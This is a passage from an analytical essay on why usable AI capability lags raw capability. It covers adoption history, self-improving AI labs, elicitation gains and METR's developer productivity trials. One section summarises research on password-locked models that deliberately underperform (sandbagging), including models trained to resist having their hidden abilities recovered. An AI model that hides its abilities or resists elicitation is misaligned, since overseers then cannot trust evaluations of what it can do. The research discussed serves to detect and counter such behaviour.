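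Adding more general-purpose technologies to the comparison does not help much, because they are so different that their average delay would be a poor guide to AI. The list of 16 reproduced in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) starts with the domestication of plants and ends with the internet.

Fast cases are more useful because they can show which conditions shorten a delay. Genetically modified cotton covered 80 percent of American cotton land within about ten years, and South African farmers reached the same share in five, partly because their government had streamlined approval. Farmers could plant the new seed in the fields they already had. But developers of genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from a discovery to regulatory approval, so the whole process took much longer than adoption alone. ChatGPT spread even faster than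 the cotton because its users already had phones, computers and internet connections.

In both cases people could use the new technology with equipment they already owned. The factory owner who only put a motor in the basement could too, but he gained little. Whether AI is more like the seed or the motor depends on how much its users have to change to benefit from it, which may differ between a hospital and an AI laboratory.

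### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI's users will have to change a great deal. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They think the effects will be gradual even if models keep improving quickly, and they do not expect progress to stall.

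Newman divides the path that they describe into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods and models. Computing power and money limit it, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas.
- *Innovation* turns models into products, such as AI code editors. Developers have to make a capable model reliable, and they often discover its faults only when people use it.
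- *Adoption* happens when people and firms start to use the products. They need time to learn, and where mistakes are dangerous they wait for a track record.
- *Diffusion* is the slower adjustment of organizations, laws and social norms. It often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control in the United States still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see what this costs.

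Slow adoption also slows invention. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten or secret, so developers cannot train a model on it in advance and have to learn from customers what needs fixing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that innovation and diffusion would proceed at human speed even if AI made the invention of new methods arbitrarily fast.

Some of their examples describe missing ability rather than a lag in using it. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were right not to rely on it, and training doctors better would not have helped. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan makes the general point that tests of a model do not show whether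 products built on it are useful. If test scores overstate what models can do, the real lag between raw and usable capability is shorter than it looks.

A 2025 guide to the essay in AI as Normal Technology gives a better example of unused ability. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. The delay ended quickly when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't need retraining because they no longer had to choose a model.

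Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging AI's spread by the number of people who have tried it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They dismiss the comparison of ChatGPT's first two months with the early growth of Netflix and Facebook, partly because a social network is of little use until other people join. ChatGPT then apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. That makes it harder to argue that AI is spreading slowly, but it does not show how much productive work those users get from it.

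Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about delay does not extend to deliberate misuse. In May 2026 they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A long lag in adoption across the economy would therefore give little protection from hackers, while defenders of hospitals and power companies would still have to get new tools approved and installed.

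The critics mostly accept that the early effects may be gradual. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is not enough to put AI in the same class as earlier inventions. The objection seems right, since a technology that later speeds up its own development could be expected to start as slowly as an ordinary one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to speed up its own development. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and that this will make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The group has since shortened its forecasts. By the time of its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, all the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately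 slowed progress. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, but they expect bottlenecks outside the AI systems to hold it back.

The two sides disagree less about delays at hospitals and law firms over the next few years than about delays in AI companies' own research, where the old causes may be weaker.

### The laboratory as its own first user

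Newman compares two AI systems to show how much depends on where a system can learn. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human ever had, because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars go back about twenty years, and in 2025 they still could not take passengers on freeways or drive in snow. Waymo had to test each stage on real roads. It later offered freeway rides but paused them nationwide in November 2026 after several cars drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

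AI research falls between chess and driving. Like AlphaZero's games, most experiments run on a company's own computers, and a failed one injures nobody. But a research project may lack the fixed rules and undisputed winner of a chess game, and a large experiment can occupy expensive processors for a long time.

An AI company that uses its models for research is its own first customer. Around 1900, toolmakers and factory owners each waited for the other to act first. At an AI company, the people who train the model work near the people who use it, and they can change the model, its tools and the researchers' routines together. The researchers already work on computers, so they don't need a new building, and no medical or transport regulator has to approve their experiments.

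Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a language model can also help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a team's data and tools. In Second Thoughts, Newman suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure them. He attributes this argument to people who expect rapid change and does not say how much he agrees with it. The argument is most plausible for tasks like programming, where much of the information the model needs is already in files it can read.

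*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation and Hyperdimensional, predicted that the leading American laboratories would automate large parts of their research and engineering, and that within a year or two their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, with AI agents making up most of the increase. It added that this automation could greatly speed up AI progress while most of the public and most policymakers hardly noticed, at least at first. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about the economy and still be badly wrong about the laboratories, and outsiders who watched only national productivity figures would miss the change.

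Laboratories have bottlenecks too. At Anthropic, people were still supplying most of the ideas, and human review had begun to delay code. A laboratory can use a new model without putting up a new building, but running hundreds of thousands of agents takes processors that it also needs for training and for its customers. If models can learn some skills only from use in the outside world, the laboratory also has to wait for customers to use its models.

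Companies may not know how to use very large numbers of AI agents at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes methods for splitting up research as a technology that people have to develop, with Anthropic's teams of AI agents as one example. In the past, a shortage of people and money usually limited research more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. That difficulty could become the greater limit if automation suddenly supplied a thousand times as many researchers. A project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last one gains little from a thousand agents, however good they are.

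Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position. It describes AI tools as already transforming research jobs and AI systems as helping to improve AI, but treats a sudden takeoff as an unlikely result. On this view, the lag inside a laboratory could be short while overall progress stayed fairly steady, because the pace would also depend on things that AI does not speed up.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

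Baily and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, give another reason research might differ from the rest of the economy. They distinguish three kinds of invention by how long each raises productivity growth.

A *light bulb* improves the work of everyone who adopts it. Once every workshop has good lighting, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. A *dynamo* is a general-purpose technology. It leads to further inventions, such as the redesigned factory, and each adds its own boost. A *microscope* makes research more efficient by improving how people observe, analyze, communicate or organize. Economists call this an invention of a method of invention. It makes discoveries easier, so it can raise growth for as long as researchers keep making them.

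Suppose that productivity normally grows by 2 percent a year. A light bulb that raises output per hour by 10 percent and takes 20 years to spread adds about half a percentage point a year to growth during that time and nothing afterwards. A microscope that permanently raises growth from 2 to 2.5 percent also adds about 10 percent to output per hour after 20 years, but 22 percent after 40. The example assumes that discoveries do not become harder to make as the easy ones run out.

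Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. They base this on sources such as patents, companies' earnings calls, and case studies of finance, health care and other industries. Writing in 2025, they saw only "green shoots" of quantitative evidence that generative AI would raise productivity.

Their distinction is about how long the gains last, so a microscope could still take a long time to become useful. Baily and colleagues themselves warn that the economy has always been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. Discoveries also take time to be applied. According to WIPO, a scientific article takes ten years on average to receive its first citation in a patent.

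AI research can avoid much of that wait because it produces better AI for researchers to use, whereas a discovery in biology seldom produces a better microscope. The company that makes a discovery in AI can use it in its next model. This is Carlsmith's capability feedback loop, and it gives companies a strong reason to remove whatever delays their own researchers.

Safety researchers can use the same tool, but their results help later research less directly. A more efficient training method makes the next model cheaper or better at research. A better test for deception makes that model safer to use, but this helps safety research only if developers would otherwise have held the model back or distrusted its work.

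### Which causes of delay carry over

Past delays show what can go wrong, but they don't give a single number of years that applies to AI. AI laboratories avoid some of these problems. Safety researchers who work inside a laboratory share many of its advantages, while those at universities or nonprofits share fewer.

The history of factories may also lead us to underestimate how much delay comes from results that are hard to measure. A factory owner who connected a loom to a motor could count the cloth it produced, but a researcher who asks a model for a new way to detect deception may have no comparable way to tell whether the answer is good. Capabilities research has this problem too, but probably less, because a model's speed, cost and test scores are easier to measure.

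Nobody has measured most of these causes separately for AI, so the strengths in the table are judgments.

| Historical cause of delay | Wider economy | Capabilities research in a laboratory | Safety research inside a laboratory | Safety research outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equipment was still worth using | Strong: firms keep old software and procedures | Weak: new models work with existing computers and code | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, for the same reason |
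| The technology cost too much | Moderate, and weaker as prices fall | Moderate: processors are limited | Moderate to strong: safety teams compete with other teams for processors | Strong: budgets are small |
| Suitable tools did not exist | Strong: each industry needs its own products | Weak: staff can build what they need | Moderate: coding tools carry over, but tools for judging alignment work are scarce | Moderate to strong: the same gap, with fewer engineers to fill it |
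| People had to reorganize their work | Strong | Moderate: human review already holds up code | Moderate, for the same reason | Moderate: small groups can change quickly but have little time to spare |
| Few people had the skills | Strong | Weak: the users work beside the model's developers | Moderate: few experts can give feedback on alignment research | Moderate to strong: they are also further from the developers |
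| Users needed permission or access | Strong in medicine and transport, weaker elsewhere | Weak, except when a company restricts a risky model | Weak, with the same exception | Strong: companies decide who gets early access |
| The technology was unfinished | Strong where mistakes are dangerous | Moderate: tests catch many errors | Strong for hard-to-verify tasks | Strong for the same tasks, often with older models |

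## Experiments on getting more out of an existing model

Some of the lag between raw and usable capability arises because people do not know the best way to use a model. Researchers can study this part directly by changing an existing model's prompt, tools or last stage of training and measuring how much better it does. Their results show how large the elicitation gap has been on particular tasks, and can be used to estimate roughly how much time a team loses when it misses a good method.

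### Five kinds of improvement

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the methods known at the time into five types.

Prompting changes the text the model receives. A user might add a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, let the model compute or look things up instead of guessing. *Scaffolding* is software that lets a model act in steps. The program might ask the model for a plan, run the code it writes, return the error messages and ask it to try again. In solution choice, the model produces many answers and a procedure picks one, such as a majority vote, a set of tests or a second model trained to predict which answers are right. The last type provides better data for *fine-tuning*, further training on a relatively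 small set of examples.

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten more points in mathematics may be worth more or less than ten more points in programming. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Suppose that developers train a model with compute *C*, and that it reaches a score of *p*\* with the new method. If a model without the method would need compute *C*′ to reach *p*\*, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

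*G* = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

In one experiment on math word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier chose among them. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. Most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to an increase of more than 5 times, and some to more than 20 times. The table gives one example of each type.

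| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Cost of each answer (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other aids | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting: step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
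| Solution choice: a verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on math word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data: training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

The one-time compute required was usually under 1 percent of that used for the original training, excluding the researchers' labor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites these results as a reason for policymakers to expect AI systems to improve after their initial training.

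The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a method tend to publish the tests on which it does well. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on a large model that had received too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the method look better. The gain was smaller with newer models. A very high gain may also mean only that larger models score barely higher on the test. The researchers extrapolated a trend to get a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on competition math problems, and they thought some of their extrapolated figures were implausible. The measure doesn't work for an agent that browses the web, because no amount of training compute enables a bare language model to open a web page.

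### Larger gains from reasoning, smaller ones from scaffolds

The most important later example is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimates the gain at about 9 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute already spent on each model. A comparison of Claude models suggests that about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. This comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms.

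The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best available agents with the best models in a basic scaffold on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. A new model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models, so a team that ignored scaffolding could fall a generation behind.

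The gain from better elicitation may be smaller for newer models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of the problems in a version of SWE-bench with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with much more. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* gives figures for the later Claude 4 Opus of 67 percent with a minimal scaffold and 74 percent with a better one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two commercial coding agents did no better on this measure than METR's own scaffolds, one of which simply has the model act, look at the result, and repeat.

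These comparisons use different models and conditions, so they only suggest a trend. The UK AI Security Institute also saw signs of convergence, but it could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less, the test had become too easy, or nobody had yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. If the trend is real, developers may now be training models to do some of what users once had to build scaffolds for. Users would then get the benefit on the day of release, much as ChatGPT's users began to use thinking models once they no longer had to select one.

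### From compute to time

A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into time by asking how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same improvement. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, it is *g*ᵗ times as large after *t* years. Setting *g*ᵗ equal to *G* gives

*t* = ln(*G*) ÷ ln(*g*).

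With *g* = 10 as an assumption, a gain of 5 is worth 0.7 years and a gain of 20 is worth 1.3 years. The answer depends heavily on *g*:

| Yearly growth in effective compute (*g*) | *G* = 5 | *G* = 10 | *G* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 0.7 years | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 50 | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |

These three growth rates come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives a best guess of 10 for progress in software alone, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. If developers also tripled their training compute every year, *g* would rise from 10 to 30, and a gain of 5 would be worth about half a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and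 2025. Older work estimated a factor of about 3 a year.

A team that misses a method with a gain of 5 can therefore get the same performance from a newer model about eight months later. The newer model will have its own elicitation gap, so a team that keeps missing such methods stays about eight months behind. While models improve this fast, poor elicitation alone seems unlikely to cause a delay as long as the one in factories. The delay is longer when progress is slow, and at *g* = 2 missing a gain of 20 would set a team back more than four years.

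The conversion covers only the step from raw to elicited capability, so it excludes the time people need to check the output and reorganize their work. It also counts narrow gains as general ones, even though a calculator helps a model only with arithmetic while a year of progress improves it at many tasks. Finally, it excludes the cost of running the model. A method that makes every answer 100 times as expensive may be affordable for one important experiment but not for thousands of agents.

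The arithmetic also has problems. Epoch AI's best guess for *g* includes improvements made after the initial training, so it already counts many of the methods that the formula is supposed to value. Excluding those improvements would make *g* lower and the times longer. Three methods with a gain of 5 each would be worth 2.1 years together if their gains multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several methods serve the same task. A gain can also change with the size of the model. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute.

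Some methods change how fast capabilities improve as well as their current level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. In the trend that best fits those three, reasoning models jump ahead once and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. A team that missed a method like that would fall further behind every year, so its lag couldn't be expressed as a fixed number of months.

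### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Nobody can measure raw capability directly, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has found all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the models' score with the password.

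On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice questions, where each example carries less information, it took a few hundred. Training on examples from one part of a task usually recovered performance on the rest, even when the researchers had used a different password for each part. Training on a subject they had never locked recovered much less.

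The quality of the examples made a large difference. Training the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made it better than Llama 7B but often left it far below its own performance with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Good examples could also fail. On a task of explaining errors in code, training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its full level, probably because it could not imitate them well.

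The researchers also tried to recover the model's ability without good examples, using only a score for whether each answer was correct. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on code, but only if the locked model was already right often enough. It worked badly on math because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever found a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

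In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger model with 70 billion parameters. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of every locked model. Examples of other tasks did not help. The same training sometimes improved models in which nobody had hidden anything, so a higher score does not prove that an ability was hidden.

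More recent results suggest that training on poor examples can sometimes be enough to recover a hidden ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) locked a model's ability to find certain errors in code, cutting its success rate from 71 to 0.7 percent. Two short steps of training on a weaker model's answers brought it back to 61 percent, although the weaker model was right only about 8 percent of the time. However, the same training reduced the original model's success rate from 71 to 24 percent, so it could destroy ability as well as reveal it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to avoid training by finding and altering the internal components that appear to suppress good answers.

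It could be harder to recover the full performance of a model that underperforms on purpose. A version that Finke and colleagues had trained to resist recovery reached only 8 percent after the same two steps. However, the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models deliberately underperforming unprompted in its tests up to October 2025.

All these experiments may make recovery look easier than it usually is. The researchers added the lock themselves, usually with a simple rule for when the model should underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the tasks well when the password was present. They found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. An ability that a model picked up by accident from its training data may be even less distinct and take more work to bring out.

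### Why recovery needs good examples or a reliable score

Many of the successful methods rely on someone who can supply a correct answer or recognize one. For example, suppose that a team chooses among many answers from a model that gives a good answer 10 percent of the time. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one good answer is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a perfect checker will find it. But if the checker accepts 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones, it will accept 9 good answers and 27 bad ones out of every 100. If the team picks an accepted answer at random, it will be good only 25 percent of the time, however many answers the model writes.

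Training on the checker's verdicts has the same weakness, and can make it worse by teaching the model to produce bad answers that the checker accepts. For code and math problems, tests and known solutions keep the error rate low. Hard-to-verify research has no such check, and Carlsmith pointed out that alignment research also has few examples of excellent work to train on. Alignment research therefore often lacks both the reliable checks and the good examples that made recovery work.

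Results from reasoning models fit this account. Epoch AI found the largest gains on tasks such as mathematics and expects easily checked tasks to keep benefiting most. OpenAI reportedly saw almost no improvement from o1-preview in personal writing. Still, only about 10 percent of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, and some open-ended tasks improved. But most of these tests have clear answers, so they don't represent research tasks well.

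Experts can partly make up for the difficulty of judging an AI agent's work by spending more time on it, such as a week on something the agent produced in five minutes. Researchers are also looking for ways to do weak-to-strong training, which means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgments. AI agents have improved one such method. According to Finke and colleagues, an earlier study used weak-to-strong training to recover almost all the hidden performance of simple locked models, first training them on a weak model's examples and then using the weak model to score their answers.

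Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under common assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that cannot be removed, even if the labels are cleaned up first. Yet *Trust Functions* (2026) nearly closes the gap in practice by learning which of the weak supervisor's answers to trust. The method matched training on true answers in general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. All three have right answers or clear winners to check results against, so it remains unclear how well the method would do on a research proposal.

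### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Training can improve a model by bringing out something it could already do or by teaching it something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the type of training is not enough to tell which happened, although people often assume that learning from examples only brings out existing abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Examples from a stronger model can teach a student behavior it would never have found itself, and reinforcement learning may only make rare answers common.

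Their argument starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior. The best solution gives each answer *y* the probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) ÷ *β*) ÷ *Z*.

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives this answer, *R*(*y*) is the reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that increases with its reward, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. If a good answer had a probability of 0.001 and the usual bad answer 0.5, the good answer becomes the more likely of the two once its advantage in reward, divided by *β*, exceeds ln(500), or about 6.2. The model may then seem to have suddenly acquired a new skill, although it could already produce the answer.

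A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget, and call this set of behaviors its *accessible support*. Some behaviors are common from the start, and training only makes them more reliable. Others are rare but appear in enough samples. Making either kind more frequent is elicitation. A third group requires a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes, and a fourth is out of reach. Training creates a capability when it brings such behavior within reach, for example through search, tools or new information.

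The boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of scoring answers and the compute budget. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. A team that can make 100 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. A team that can make 100,000 will probably get about ten, but it needs a program that checks proofs to find them and train on them. The same training result would count as creation for the first team and elicitation for the second. "Raw capability" is therefore partly a matter of definition, and a claim about it needs to state a budget and a way of recognizing success.

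Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training models to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size had done with one. The trained models performed worse than the scaffolded ones, but using larger models, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model with only a short chain of thought cannot, so it adds ability to the system. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for a small model. The scaffold the small model wrote for itself helped somewhat, and those written by stronger models helped much more, but the best ones turned regularities in the test into ordinary program code. Part of the improvement therefore came from the stronger models'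 work, not from unused ability in the small one.

A compute-equivalent gain does not measure hidden ability, because some gains come from teaching the model something new. When a small model learns from a larger model's explanations, for example, much of the gain may be new knowledge. This difference affects how long a lag lasts. Anyone with access to a model can try a better prompt right away, but creating a new ability takes new data, tools or training. Carlsmith's worry that people will have an AI capable of excellent alignment research but fail to get that research out of it applies only to abilities the model already has.

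### When a failed attempt shows a limit

A team that tries hard to improve a model and fails usually can't conclude that the model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets for thinking and let them resubmit their answers, but it describes its results as a lower bound because more elaborate search might do better. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the prompts, tools and other test conditions is really a claim about how someone tested the model.

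Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes when fine-tuning can support an upper limit on a model's capability. The training tasks have to resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model which underperforms on the test would also underperform in training. The training has to penalize that underperformance, so people must be able to recognize the model's best work or demonstrate something as good. The training also has to be effective enough to remove the underperformance with the examples available. The paper is mainly about dangerous abilities, but it notes that the same reasoning applies to getting safety work out of powerful AI agents.

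Each condition can fail for ordinary reasons. With only ten tasks, split evenly between training and testing, the one on which the model underperforms may not be among those used for training. Human examples may teach a model to work in a way that does not suit it. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so imitating the experts could have made them worse. Any limit these tests find also applies only to the methods available at the time, and Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training improve.

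Hidden-ability experiments help show whether a training method is strong enough to recover a hidden ability, but only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed. In alignment research, nobody knows what a model's best work would look like, and the people judging it may not recognize it. So a team that gets only mediocre research from a model has weak grounds for concluding that the model can do no better.

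## Trials and surveys of people working with AI tools

In an elicitation experiment, researchers usually know the right answers and can spend weeks improving a model's score. People who use AI at work have to learn what the model is good for while finishing a job. Researchers can estimate how much these people gain by timing them with and without AI or by asking them, and the results of the two methods have been very different.

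### The 2025 trial

In the best-known timed trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Earlier experiments had mostly found gains. In one, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56 percent faster, but such exercises are a small part of most programmers' work, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without more work getting done.

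METR tried to avoid both problems. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add in a project they already worked on, with tasks averaging two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the flip, nobody could make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

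The effect is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

In the raw data, *S* was 34 percent. But the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated *S* at 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The developers' error was specific to AI, since they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, and their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. This misjudgment of AI could lengthen the lag between raw and usable capability,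 because people who cannot tell whether a tool is helping will find it hard to learn when to use it.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. First, the developers were optimistic about AI, which presumably led them to use it where it slowed them down. Second, they knew their projects very well, with an average of five years and 1,500 contributions, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Third, the projects were large and about ten years old, with over a million lines of code. Fourth, much of the knowledge needed to change them was unwritten. Fifth, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

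In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up the AI's work took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as speculative because they had too few tasks to test each cause separately.

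One participant worked on jsdom, which he describes on domenic.me as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who has worked on such a project for years needs a model's general knowledge of JavaScript less than a newcomer does. Becker and colleagues therefore think AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

Poor elicitation may have contributed to the slowdown, but the evidence was unclear. The developers had the models generate little text per task, and more elaborate methods might have made the answers more reliable. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as the others. This is some evidence against a very short learning period, but it doesn't rule out a longer one, since 50 hours is little more than a working week.

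Becker and colleagues also had preliminary results from AI agents working alone on several of the same projects. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a correct solution, but they typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules. METR had elicited much of the ability to do these tasks, but the projects could not use the agents' code until a person finished it.

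### The follow-up that people did not want to join

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Participants | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
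|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning (10 developers) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new (47 developers) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals include zero, so they do not rule out that AI made no difference. Even so, METR thinks, largely based on its conversations with developers, that AI was probably speeding them up by early 2026, but it considers its own data weak evidence of how much.

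The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

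Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and that AI cuts the time by 5 percent on 70 of them and by 60 percent on the other 30. The true saving across all the tasks is 21.5 percent. If the developer keeps 20 of the 30 tasks that gain most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only about 12 percent. Developers missing from the trial may bias the result in the same direction if they are the ones who benefit most from AI.

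TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6 percent. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the reduction was 12 percent, compared with 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20 percent. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup. In METR's report, 30 to 50 percent of developers held back some tasks, so the share of missing tasks could be much smaller.

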